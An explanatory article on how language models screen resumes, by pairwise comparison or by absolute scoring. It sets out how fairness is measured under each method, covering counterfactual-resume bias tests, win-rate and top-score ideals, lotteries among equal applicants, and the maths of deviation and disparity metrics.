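# Pairwise comparison and absolute scoring in resume screening by language models: how each works and what counts as fair

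## What are the two ways a language model can screen job applicants?

Resume screening is the stage of hiring when an employer decides from written applications which candidates to consider further. Recruiters read the resumes, often with the help of software that searches for keywords. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also screen resumes. An employer or software vendor gives the model the job description, one or more resumes and a request for a judgment, and the model returns the judgment as text.

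A language model can screen job applicants in two main ways. In direct comparison, the model sees two resumes for the same job and names the stronger applicant, or a tie if the prompt allows it. In score-and-shortlist, the model scores each resume alone against the job description, and the applicants with the highest scores advance. The choice of method affects how often the model has to run, what its answers mean, and what counts as a fair result.

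*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested six ways of asking a model to screen resumes. Four of them judge each resume by itself, using a yes-or-no shortlist decision, a category from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, or a checklist of qualifications. The other two compare resumes, either by choosing between two or by ranking four.

### Scoring 41 applicants

Suppose that 41 people apply for one job. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on sets of 41 resumes per job and published their prompts.

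In their scoring prompt, the model is given the role of an expert hiring manager, one resume and the job description. It has to rate the match from 1 (poor) to 100 (excellent), with the instruction to "Use the full range and be precise." It answers with a single line containing the score, but in a second version of the prompt it has to write two or three sentences of explanation first. The software runs a separate prompt for each resume, so 41 resumes produce 41 scores, and no prompt contains information about the other 40 applicants.

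The employer then needs a rule for turning scores into a shortlist. One option is a cutoff, such as advancing everyone who scores 75 or above, however many that is. The other is to fill a fixed number of places. Suppose there are five places and the top scores are 88, 85, 85, 82, 82 and 82. Three applicants are tied for the last two places, so the employer needs another rule to choose among them, and that rule may have little to do with merit. Greenhouse, a maker of recruiting software, sorts candidates into match categories and orders each category by application date, so a recruiter who works down the list reaches the earliest applicants in each category first.

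A cutoff that suits one model may not suit another, because models use the scale differently. Roy and colleagues asked four models for both a score and a yes-or-no decision on the same resumes, then found the cutoff that best reproduced each model's decisions. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. An employer with a cutoff of 60 would therefore reject some resumes that MiniMax-M3 shortlists in its yes-or-no answers, and let through some that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejects. Even with the best cutoff for each model, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on shortlisted and on rejected resumes) ranged from 78% to 99%.

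### Comparing 41 applicants

In their comparison prompt, Tan and colleagues give the model the job description and two resumes, labelled A and B. They ask which candidate is the stronger match and tell the model to declare a tie if the two are equally suitable. The model answers A, B or Tie.

The 41 applicants form 41 × 40 / 2 = 820 pairs, where dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. A model's answer can depend on which resume comes first, so careful users show each pair in both orders, which takes 1,640 runs. That is 40 times as many as scoring requires, and each run processes two resumes instead of one. If a 42nd person applies late, scoring requires one more score, while pairwise comparison requires 41 more pairs.

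The simplest way to turn the verdicts into a ranking is to give each applicant 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If the model compares every pair of applicants once, each applicant finishes with a total between 0 and 40, and the employer selects those with the highest totals.

Counting works less well when applicants meet only some of the others, because three wins over weak opponents then look the same as three wins over strong ones. *OpenDeepThink* (2026), a system that ranks candidate solutions to problems by letting each meet four random rivals, uses the Bradley–Terry model instead of raw win rates for this reason. The model dates from 1952. It gives every competitor *i* a positive strength π<sub>i</sub> and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at

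P(i beats j) = π<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>).

The odds that applicant i beats applicant j are then π<sub>i</sub> / π<sub>j</sub>, the ratio of their strengths. If three applicants have strengths 6, 2 and 1, the strongest beats the middle one with odds of 3 to 1 (75%), and the middle one beats the weakest with odds of 2 to 1 (67%). Multiplying these odds gives 6 to 1 (86%) for the strongest against the weakest. The model can therefore use an incomplete set of comparisons to estimate the odds between two applicants who were never compared directly.

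Software estimates the strengths by searching for the values that make the observed verdicts most probable. The basic formula doesn't cover ties, so *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) credits half a win to each side, as in simple counting. The method assumes that the verdicts roughly fit a single ordering. If a language model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of strengths can reproduce all three verdicts, and the best fit gives A, B and C the same strength.

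With Bradley–Terry, an employer can skip most of the 820 pairs. *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for search in mathematics, pairs its candidates as in a Swiss-style chess tournament. The first round is random, and each later round pairs candidates that have similar numbers of wins and haven't yet been compared. With 41 applicants, one would sit out each round, so six rounds would take 120 comparisons. The employer would need to test whether six rounds are enough.

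Large pools can be ranked using a much smaller share of the pairs. In an experiment on peer review, *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) recovered a good ranking of scientific papers from less than 2% of all possible pairs. For 41 applicants, though, 2% is only 16 pairs, too few to include everyone, and linking all 41 into one ranking takes at least 40. For 1,000 applicants, 2% is about 10,000 pairs, which is still ten times the number of runs that scoring would need.

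### What a score and a verdict mean

An absolute score describes how well one resume fits one job, so it has a meaning even if only one person applies, and the employer can check it against a pass mark. A pairwise comparison shows only which of two resumes is stronger, so the employer cannot use it to learn whether anyone in the pool can do the job. A may be judged stronger than B when both are excellent or when both are unqualified. Bradley–Terry strengths have the same limitation because only their ratios matter, so strengths of 60, 20 and 10 predict exactly the same results as 6, 2 and 1. *SABER-Math* notes of its own rankings that a high rank may mean only the best of weak alternatives.

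A model that scores applicants one at a time never has to choose between them, so many can end up with the same score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how often this happens with pairs of chatbot answers in which one was known to be better. When GPT-4o scored each answer alone on a nine-point scale, its most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of the pairs. On a 99-point scale, 20% tied. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the share fell from 35% to 24% with the longer scale. These texts were not resumes, but the result suggests that a 100-point scale does not guarantee 100 usable distinctions between applicants.

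The scale can also shift. An 82 from one model or prompt may not mean the same as an 82 from another, so scores collected before and after a software update may not be comparable. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) argues for pairwise comparisons on the grounds that they are less sensitive to this drift. The argument is about sorting scientific papers, and it holds only if the pairwise verdicts are reasonably consistent.

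### Testing for bias with counterfactual resumes

Real applicants differ in experience, education and much else, so a gap between groups in real hiring data does not by itself show what caused it. Economists who study discrimination have long addressed this problem with correspondence studies, in which they send fictitious resumes to real job postings and vary details such as the name (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*). Tests of language models do the same with counterfactual resumes, which are copies of one resume that differ only in a detail meant to be irrelevant to the job. These tests can use many more resumes because a model evaluates them instead of a human recruiter. Hoffmann and colleagues built 10,800 freelancer profiles, combined each with 16 project descriptions and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate all 172,800 combinations one at a time on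 a ten-point scale. The first names suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arabic man.

A marker is a detail that suggests an applicant's ethnicity or gender. Names are the most familiar markers, but employers can delete them, so Tan and colleagues wanted to know what remains. For each of 100 Singaporean job descriptions, a language model wrote a fictitious applicant's resume with deliberate weaknesses, such as too few years of experience, so that scores could rise as well as fall. The researchers then made 40 copies with markers, five for each of eight groups formed from four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian) and two genders. With the original, this gave 41 versions of the same applicant for each job.

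The markers were languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Mandarin and Hokkien signaled a Chinese applicant, Bharatanatyam dance an Indian woman, and building custom PCs a man. The researchers chose these stereotypes on purpose and checked that they worked as signals. Models asked to guess ethnicity from the resumes scored between 0.925 and 0.997 on F1, an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect.

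The 41st copy has no markers and serves as the neutral baseline. It leaves out the section on languages and interests, because almost any language or hobby would hint at some group. A marked copy therefore differs from the baseline both in hinting at a group and in having that section.

In the scoring test, the models scored all 41 copies. In the comparison test, Tan and colleagues paired each marked copy only with the baseline, in both orders. This takes 80 runs per job and leaves out most of the 820 possible pairs. The test therefore never compares a "Chinese" copy directly with a "Malay" copy, but compares the two groups by their separate results against the baseline.

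Audits of real hiring instead use the impact ratio, which is the selection rate of the less selected group divided by that of the more selected group. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who are chosen. If 50 men and 50 women apply and the employer shortlists 10 men and 7 women, the selection rates are 20% and 14%, and the impact ratio is 14 / 20 = 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, a common benchmark in the United States, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Employ's *Talent Fit AI Brief* describes this benchmark and sets a stricter target of 0.9 for the company's own screening tool.

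The impact ratio is easy to over-interpret. With one more woman on the shortlist, the ratio in the example would be exactly 0.8. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises fixed thresholds because they can flag chance differences in small groups and can miss real disparities in large ones. An impact ratio from real applicants also reflects both the screener's behaviour and any differences in qualifications between the groups. Counterfactual resumes remove those differences, but their applicants are fictional.

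### Which procedure do employers use?

Vendors' own documents point mostly to judging each applicant alone, though not always with a language model and not always with a number.

Oracle's *Redwood Experience* describes a feature, off by default, in which generative AI rates an application from 0 to 5 against the job's requirements. Workday, which says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, offers a tool called HiredScore Spotlight that grades applicants from A to D. According to its release note *Wednesday, 5th August* (2026), customers can now opt in to a version in which a language model checks the resume against each qualification separately. Applicants who meet all the basic qualifications receive an A or B, depending partly on preferred qualifications. Employ, which sells the recruiting systems Lever, Jobvite and JazzHR, has a language model decide only whether a candidate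 is a suitable fit, "with no consideration of the other candidates in the pipeline." This is closer to applying an implicit cutoff than to giving a score. Employ also reserves the right to switch models and does not routinely notify customers of the change, so the cutoff could move without their knowledge.

Other products work in the same way, though it isn't clear that they screen with language models. UKG computes a match score from 0% to 100% as a weighted average over skills, education, experience and licences, and tells recruiters that it "is not a relative score." Greenhouse sorts candidates into its categories by criteria that the hiring team sets and weights.

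A ranked list can come from sorting individual scores, without comparing applicants directly. In January 2026 two job applicants sued the hiring platform Eightfold, and their complaint, *Kistler et al v. Eightfold AI Inc*, alleges that its software ranks applicants relative to one another. According to the complaint, the software does this by sorting individual match scores, which run from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. With only eleven possible scores, a pool of 41 applicants must contain ties. The complaint also describes a language model that supplies only some of the inputs, while a separate system trained on past hiring outcomes produces the score. These are allegations, though many quote Eightfold's own publications.

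*Agentic AI for Human Resources* (Yuksel, Anees and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest example of a hiring tool built on comparison, a system from the company aiXplain that is available online. A language model ranks groups of five to ten candidates at a time. One ranking of ten candidates contains 45 pairwise results, and the software merges the rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists. The system also writes a separate assessment of each candidate, so it combines both approaches. The number of employers using it is unknown.

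An employer may not use a feature that is available to it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination suit in federal court in California, Workday argued in November 2026 that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that, of the employers at issue in one of Workday's arguments, 112 had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not. These are Workday's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them.

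It is also hard to know how much weight recruiters give the output. Greenhouse's *Talent Matching, bias audits and transparency* states that its tool cannot advance or reject anyone automatically, but a recruiter who reads only the top category effectively rejects everyone else. Vendors' documents also do not cover recruiters who use a general-purpose chatbot on their own. Someone who pastes in two resumes and asks which is better has run a direct comparison, usually in only one order and with no record an auditor could check.

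## What would a fair result look like under each method?

Under either method, the fair result depends on the premise that the test resumes differ only in details irrelevant to the job. Tan and colleagues left out job descriptions that asked for a particular ethnicity or language so that this premise would hold. If it does, all 41 versions of an applicant are equally qualified, and a fair screener should treat them alike.

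### A win rate of one half

The win rate is a group's average result in direct comparisons, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. For example, a marked copy that beats the neutral baseline when shown first and ties when shown second gets (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. In Tan and colleagues' test, each group's win rate is an average over 1,000 verdicts (5 copies × 100 jobs × 2 orders).

The ideal win rate is 0.5. The two resumes in a comparison always share one point between them. Suppose that a model ignores the markers but has some preference for the resume that comes first, which earns p points on average. The marked copy then earns p when it comes first and 1 − p when it comes second, and its average is

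[p + (1 − p)] / 2 = 0.5.

This is true for any p, so a model with position bias can still reach the ideal if the test runs both orders. If the marked copy always came first, a model with p = 0.7 would show a win rate of 0.7 even if it didn't react to the markers.

### A top-score rate of 100%

The top-score rate is the share of a group's resumes that get the highest score given for a job, ties included. If the highest score for a nursing job is 82, and two of the five copies for Malay women get 82, the group's rate for that job is 40%.

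The ideal is 100% for every group. If the markers are irrelevant, every copy deserves the same score, so all of them should tie for the top. Any shared score meets this ideal, whether all 41 copies score 68 or all 41 score 100.

They define the rate as the fraction of jobs in which "a resume from that group" gets the maximum, which could mean that one of the group's five copies is enough. A group could then reach 100% even if the other four fell short. Counting each copy separately avoids this and fits their explanation that all 41 versions should tie.

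The group rates also leave out the baseline. If a model scores all 40 marked copies at 80 and the baseline at 70, every group has a top-score rate of 100%. If the model showed the same preference in pairwise comparisons, the marked copies would beat the baseline every time, giving a win rate of 1 instead of 0.5.

### Why the two ideals differ in kind

A win rate is an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A model that always prefers the marked copy for 50 jobs and always prefers the baseline for the other 50 has a win rate of 0.5, even though the markers determine every verdict.

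Scores have to match exactly to meet the top-score ideal. If one copy gets an extra point, all the others miss the top score for that job, so even a little random noise lowers the top-score rate a lot. If a scorer ignores the markers and gives each copy 75 with a probability of 90% and 76 with a probability of 10%, the chance that at least one of 41 copies gets 76 is 1 − 0.9<sup>41</sup>, or about 99%. The average top-score rate is therefore only about 11%. If an employer compared the same scores in pairs, the expected win rate would be exactly 0.5, because each copy is as likely as its opponent to get the extra point.

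Some very simple screeners show how much each ideal rules out.

| Screener | Result with equal applicants | Meets the ideal? |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "tie" | Win rate of 0.5 | Yes |
| Tosses a coin between the two resumes | Win rate of about 0.5 | Yes, apart from chance |
| Always picks the first resume, with both orders run | Win rate of 0.5 | Yes |
| Gives every resume 75 | Top-score rate of 100% | Yes |
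| Tosses a coin between scores of 70 and 80 | Top-score rate of about 50% | No |
| Draws a random score from 1 to 100 | Top-score rate of about 3% | No |

Over 1,000 verdicts, the coin toss between resumes would usually give a win rate between 0.47 and 0.53. None of the six screeners reads the resumes, so none is useful to an employer. A scorer that gives everyone 75 would score a surgeon and a school-leaver equally for a surgeon's job. Meeting either ideal therefore does not show whether a model can recognise a better applicant.

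### Declining to choose between equals

A model that tosses a coin and a model that recognises a tie can have the same win rate. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, set a stricter ideal that separates them. For each job, they divide everything that a resume could contain into relevant and irrelevant attributes, then state two rules:

- If one candidate has all the relevant attributes of the other and at least one more, the screener should prefer that candidate.
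- If both have the same relevant attributes, the screener should be indifferent and decline to choose.

The test of the second rule is how often a model declines to choose between equally qualified candidates, ideally 100% of the time. A model that tosses a coin between the two resumes scores 0%, as does one that always picks the first. A model that answers A, B or "tie" at random scores about 33%, although its win rate is 0.5. A model that always answers "tie" scores 100%, but it fails the first rule whenever one candidate is better.

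Under this stricter ideal, every pair has to end in a tie, so errors no longer cancel. Likewise, the top-score ideal requires every copy to get the same score.

Castleman and colleagues argue that any choice between equals suggests that irrelevant information influenced the decision. This is true if irrelevant information includes the order of the resumes, since a model that always picks the first one is not reacting to ethnicity or gender. Failing the stricter ideal therefore shows that a model chooses arbitrarily, but only a comparison between groups can show whether its choices favour one of them.

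Castleman and colleagues also argue from the harm each mistake can do. A model that wrongly declines to choose takes up a recruiter's time, but one that chooses wrongly may deny a qualified person the chance of a job. Many screening systems cannot decline because they have to produce a ranking. For those systems, Castleman and colleagues fall back on the weaker ideal that each group should win about half of its comparisons between equally qualified candidates.

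### Five interviews for 41 equal applicants

Suppose a model meets the strictest version of either ideal and all 41 applicants tie. An employer with time for only five interviews still has to choose. A lottery would give each applicant a chance of 5 in 41, or about 12%.

Looking harder for a difference in merit doesn't settle the choice between equal candidates. Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, considers scarce goods that people cannot share, such as jobs and school places. He argues that if two candidates differ in a relevant way, their claims were never equal, and that using an irrelevant difference treats one of them unjustly. When candidates are equal, he prefers a lottery because it gives each of them an equal chance in place of the good itself.

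The philosopher John Broome developed the theory behind this argument. According to Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly*, Broome holds that fairness requires equal treatment of equal claims, and that it is perfectly fair if nobody gets anything. On this view, interviewing none of the 41 would be fairer than any lottery. A lottery is second best, since five people get an interview and 36 don't, but it is fairer than just picking five. The employer's need to hire someone can be a good enough reason to accept the lottery.

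All this assumes that applicants have a claim to an interview, meaning the employer owes them something as a matter of fairness. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, hold that a job opening gives people such claims, based on merit. Readers who think employers may choose freely among qualified applicants will not accept this assumption.

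Employers often break ties by list order, which may not be neutral. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives the example of a company that considers candidates as they apply. People with friends at the company hear about the job first, so they get an advantage even if the company judges each candidate fairly. Sorting tied applicants by application date, as Greenhouse does within its match categories, carries the same risk if the recruiter stops partway down the list. Dwork and Ilvento propose shuffling the candidates, then going down the list with a fair screener until the places are full. If the screener accepts all 41, this amounts to a lottery.

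Lotteries matter more when several employers use the same software. Suppose the same 41 people apply to ten employers, each offering five interviews, and all 41 tie every time. If every employer breaks the tie by the same fixed rule, the same five people get all the interviews and the other 36 get none. With ten separate lotteries, each person has a 27% chance of getting no interviews ((36/41)<sup>10</sup>), so on average about 11 people would get none. Jain and colleagues use this kind of repeated rejection as a second argument for randomising.

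Real scores rarely produce a 41-way tie, so selectors need to decide how close two applicants have to be to count as equal. *Organizations selecting people* (Boyle, 1997) argues that selectors should treat all candidates who are "not measurably different" as equals. By that standard, applicants with scores of 75 and 76 belong in the same draw if the model's scores vary by a point for no good reason.

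Jain and colleagues go further and defend weighted lotteries. They take up Broome's argument that if equal claims deserve equal chances, someone with a slightly weaker claim should still have some chance. In their simplest version, each applicant's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. Two applicants with claims of 0.76 and 0.75 competing for one place would have chances of 50.3% and 49.7%. The drawback is that the employer sometimes passes over the stronger applicant.

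### Individual fairness and group parity

The idea behind both ideals is much older than hiring software. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, traced quarrels to cases in which equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the principle of treating like cases alike into a mathematical condition, now known as individual fairness. For any two people x and y, it requires that

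D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d(x, y) measures how different the two people are for the task, from 0 (no difference) to 1. M(x) gives the probability of each possible outcome for x, and D measures how far apart M(x) and M(y) are. If two applicants differ by 0.1, their chances of an interview may differ by at most ten percentage points. Counterfactual resumes differ by 0, so every copy must have the same chances.

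Individual fairness is a condition on chances, so a lottery satisfies it. A scorer that tosses a coin between 70 and 80 for each copy also satisfies it, although its top-score rate is only about 50%. The top-score ideal is therefore stricter than individual fairness. The win-rate ideal is less strict, since a model can reach 0.5 by favouring marked copies for half the jobs and the baseline for the other half.

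For a scorer with no randomness, individual fairness and the top-score ideal are nearly the same. Its score for a given copy never changes, so equal chances mean equal scores. Tan and colleagues set each model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0. An exact tie is therefore a reasonable standard for their test, though some models' average scores still changed slightly between runs.

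Dwork and colleagues point out that treating everyone identically always satisfies individual fairness, so a scorer that gives everyone 75 passes even though it doesn't distinguish between candidates. They therefore use individual fairness as a constraint, and the employer picks the screener that best serves its goals among those that satisfy it.

Group parity, which Dwork and colleagues call statistical parity, compares groups instead of individuals. It requires each outcome to be equally common in every group, so that, for instance, the same share of men and women get an interview. Dwork and colleagues argue that this is not enough. A company that expects an audit might interview enough minority candidates to equalize its selection rates without making sure that it invites the strongest ones, who could compete for the job. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) works through a small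 hiring dataset in which the selection rate is 0.33 for both men and women, yet some applicants fare worse than others with similar qualifications.

In a test with counterfactual resumes, individual fairness guarantees group parity. Every copy in one group has a counterpart in each other group with the same qualifications, applying for the same job, so if counterparts have equal chances, the group averages are equal too. Dwork and colleagues prove more generally that, under individual fairness, the gap between two groups' selection rates can be no larger than the average difference that remains after matching their members as closely as possible. In a real applicant pool that difference may be large, and a screener can then satisfy individual fairness while selecting the groups at very different rates.

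Equal chances can also produce unequal results in a single draw. With five interviews and eight groups, at least three groups get no interview, even if the lottery is fair. A quota can even out the numbers but make people's chances unequal. In an example based on Dwork and Ilvento, ten places are open to five people from group A and 25 equally qualified people from group B, and half of the places must go to group A. Everyone in group A gets a place, compared with one in five people in group B.

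### What if a hobby is relevant to the job?

Everything so far depends on the markers being irrelevant, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Aristotle observed that everyone wants awards to follow merit, but that people mean different things by merit. Tan and colleagues concede that a robotics club may suggest technical interest or problem-solving skill. Another of their markers is the St. John Ambulance Brigade, which an employer might well value in a nurse.

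If a marker is relevant to a job, neither ideal is right for that job, but the error is much larger for the top-score rate. The robotics club appears in one of the five copies for Chinese men and one of the five for Indian men. Suppose a model gives these two copies 78 for a software job and the other 39 versions 75. The top-score rate is then 20% for each of these two groups and 0% for the other six. In direct comparisons, the two copies beat the baseline and all the others tie with it, so the win rate is 0.6 for the two groups and 0.5 for the rest. Giving credit for the club is defensible, but it lowers the average top-score rate from 100% to 5%, while the average win rate only rises from 0.5 to 0.525. Declining to choose would also be a mistake in the two pairs with a robotics club.

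Gaps between groups are a safer guide to fairness if relevant details are spread evenly across the groups, but Tan and colleagues' markers spread them unevenly. Seven of the ten activities for Chinese applicants include a position of responsibility, such as captain, president or section leader, compared with three of ten for Caucasian applicants, one for Indian applicants and none for Malay applicants. The resume copies with Chinese and Caucasian markers also did best in the experiment, so some of their advantage could be a reward for leadership.

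Tan and colleagues give two replies to the relevance objection. First, the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. This makes it unlikely that the results come from particular hobbies suiting particular jobs, but it doesn't address leadership, which is useful in almost any job. Their second reply is stronger. They tested four models on resumes that differed from the baseline only in a line listing languages, and the version with the Chinese-associated language had the highest win rate in all four. The gap between the highest and lowest groups ranged from 0.008 to 0.133.

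Leadership cannot explain that result, but the usefulness of Mandarin might. About 74% of Singapore's population is Chinese, and an employer could value Mandarin for dealing with customers even if the job description doesn't mention it. Dwork and colleagues consider the measure of similarity one of the hardest parts of their approach. They want it to be public and open to challenge, and suggest that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organisation could propose it. An employer would then have to state before screening whether Mandarin counts towards the job.

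## Why can a screener miss the fair result and still treat groups alike?

A test with eight groups gives eight win rates or eight top-score rates for each model. Tan and colleagues reduce these to two numbers, each from 0 to 1. Deviation from the ideal is how far the average rate is from the fair result, and group disparity is how far apart the best-treated and worst-treated groups are. Eight rates can be close together but far from the fair result, so a model can have a large deviation and a small disparity. When the 18 models gave scores without explanations, for example, the average deviation was 0.70 and the average disparity was 0.06.

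### The formulas

Disparity has the same formula under both methods:

disparity = highest group rate − lowest group rate.

Deviation has one formula for each method:

deviation in comparisons = |mean win rate − 0.5| / 0.5

deviation in scoring = 1 − mean top-score rate.

The top-score rate is a fraction here, so 20% becomes 0.2. Each of the eight groups counts equally towards the mean. A mean win rate can differ from its ideal by at most 0.5, so dividing the difference by 0.5 makes the maximum 1. A mean top-score rate can differ from its ideal by as much as 1, so that difference needs no scaling.

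There are several ways to summarise the gaps between more than two groups. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) recommends reporting the largest gap, based on conversations with legal experts, and this is what disparity measures. Castleman and colleagues' standard covers something close to both numbers, since it says a fair system should rarely overrate candidates and should do so about equally often in every group.

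### In comparisons, neither number fixes the other

Suppose all eight groups have a win rate of 0.6 against the baseline. The disparity is 0 and the deviation is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The model picks marked copies slightly more often than the baseline, whichever group the markers suggest. It may simply be picking resumes that have a section on languages and hobbies. If all the applicants in a real pool filled in that section, none of them would gain an advantage over the others. If some left it out, they would be at a disadvantage, but the disparity would not show this because they are not one of the eight groups.

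Now suppose four groups have a win rate of 0.7 and the other four 0.3. The mean is 0.5, so the deviation is a perfect 0, but the disparity is 0.4. If the first four are the male groups, the model favours men over women in every ethnicity. The deviation would still be 0 if four groups won every comparison and the other four lost every one. The formula averages the win rates before measuring the distance from 0.5, so win rates above 0.5 can cancel out those below it.

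Only a very large deviation limits disparity. If marked copies win almost every comparison, no group can be far behind the others. With eight groups, this limit starts to matter only above a deviation of 0.75.

### In scoring, a perfect average leaves no room for gaps

No group's top-score rate can exceed 100%, so if the mean is 100%, every group is at 100% and the disparity is 0. But the disparity can also be 0 when the mean is lower. If eight groups each get the top score 20% of the time, the disparity is 0 and the deviation is 0.8.

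Between these cases, deviation sets a ceiling on disparity. Take G groups with a deviation of d.

- The groups' shortfalls from 100% add up to G·d. The gap between the best and worst groups is no larger than the worst group's shortfall, so it is at most G·d.
- The groups' rates add up to G·(1 − d). The gap is also no larger than the best group's rate, so it is at most G·(1 − d).
- No gap between two rates can exceed 1.

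Together, these give

disparity ≤ min(1, G·d, G·(1 − d)).

With eight groups, the ceiling is 0.4 at a deviation of either 0.05 or 0.95. At 0.05, seven groups at 100% and one at 60% reach it. At 0.95, one group at 40% and seven at 0% reach it.

Eight groups can have any disparity when the deviation is between 0.125 and 0.875. Tan and colleagues' average deviation of 0.70 is in this range, so the small average disparity reported with it is a separate finding, not a by-product of the formulas. The largest possible disparity also rises with the number of groups. With a deviation of 0.05, two groups can be at most 0.1 apart, while eight can be up to 0.4 apart. A small average deviation is therefore weaker evidence that groups are treated alike when an audit covers many of them.

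### How random noise produces a large deviation

The earlier example of a scorer that sometimes adds a stray point extends to pools of any size. Suppose that every resume gets 80 points, except for a small chance q of getting 81 instead. The chance is the same for every group. In a pool of n resumes, a given resume can reach the top score in two ways. Either it gets 81, which has probability q, or all n resumes get 80, which has probability (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. Its chance of a top score is therefore

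(1 − q)<sup>n</sup> + q.

With q = 0.05, the result depends heavily on the size of the pool.

| Resumes in the pool | Expected top-score rate | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 82% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.35 |
| 20 | 41% | 0.59 |
| 41 | 17% | 0.83 |
| 100 | 6% | 0.94 |

The scorer is the same in every row. A larger pool only makes it more likely that someone gets the extra point, and then everyone at 80 falls short of the top score. In pairwise comparisons of the same scores, the expected win rate is still 0.5 for every group, whatever q is. Noise unrelated to group can therefore produce a large deviation under scoring while the deviation in comparisons stays near 0.

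Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, writes that among equally good items, the one with the largest upward error gets the highest score, and its overestimate grows with the number of competitors. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the highest of two scores is on average 0.6 points too high, and the highest of 41 is about 2.2 points too high. If the scores also have enough decimal places to rule out ties, only one resume per job can get the top score, so the expected top-score rate is 1 in 41, or 2.4%, however small the errors are.

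The direction of the errors matters too. A scorer that normally gives 81 but drops to 80 for 5% of resumes has the same spread as the one in the table. Its top-score rate is 95% even with 41 resumes, because each error affects only the resume that lost the point.

The rate also depends on the counting rule. The table counts each copy separately. If one top-scoring copy is enough to count its whole group of five, the rate for 41 resumes rises from 17% to 35%.

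Real models at temperature 0 are less random than this scorer. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same scores in ten repeated runs, so if its top-score rates fall short of 100%, variation between runs cannot be the reason. But a model that always repeats its answers can still have scores that depend on wording in arbitrary ways, such as giving a point more for pottery than for yoga. If these differences affect all groups equally, they lower the top-score rate in the same way as random noise.

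Stray points may not be spread evenly across groups. In the earlier robotics club example, 5% of the marked copies earned extra points, the same share as in the noise example, but they were always the same two, so the disparity is 0.2. The deviation alone doesn't show whether a scorer gives out stray points at random or gives them to particular groups.

### Chance creates some disparity as well

The scorer in the noise example treats every group alike, but its measured disparity would rarely be exactly 0. In a test the size of Tan and colleagues', each group has 500 copies and receives 25 extra points on average. By chance, the highest and lowest totals among eight groups typically differ by about 14 points, for instance 32 and 18, so the expected disparity is about 0.03 even though the true difference is zero. For a comparer that tosses a coin 1,000 times per group, the expected disparity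 is about 0.045.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways to summarise differences between groups, including the highest rate minus the lowest. All six overstated the true differences. In simulations with about 5,000 people, dividing them into more and smaller groups increased the error. To correct it, they take the variance of the group rates and subtract the amount they estimate sampling error alone would produce.

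The correction can change the conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year and checked how often it recognised high earners in each racial and age group. The uncorrected intervals ruled out equal performance across the groups, but the corrected ones did not. Anyone evaluating a resume screener should therefore compare a small disparity with what chance would produce before drawing conclusions from it.

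Top-score rates from small tests are especially hard to interpret. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, made 31 versions of each of 20 resumes and tested nine models. The minority groups' average scores were within 0.13 points of the Anglo group's on a 100-point scale, but the top-score rates had very wide confidence intervals, and the ranking of the groups reversed between models. With 20 base resumes, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The pool was also smaller than Tan and colleagues', so deviations from the two tests are not directly comparable. The same 5% noise gives a top-score rate of 17% among 41 resumes and 25% among 31.

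### Equal groups can hide unequal treatment of individuals

Random errors that affect all groups equally still harm individual applicants. Someone who misses an interview because another applicant got an extra point by chance has a reason to complain, though not of discrimination.

*A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) separates the two problems by using indices that economists developed to measure income inequality. The chosen indices split total inequality into a part between groups and a part within them. In one example, ten people belong to three groups and a classifier accepts half of each group, so it is perfectly fair by acceptance rates. However, it rejects two of the five people who deserve to be accepted and accepts two of the five who don't.

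In the noise example, all the inequality is within groups, because every group has the same chance of a top score but some copies get one and others don't. Disparity doesn't measure this inequality at all. Deviation under scoring includes some of it, but also counts other differences, such as a gap between the baseline and the marked copies. If the baseline gets 80 for every job and every marked copy gets 70, the deviation is 1 even though the marked copies all get the same score.

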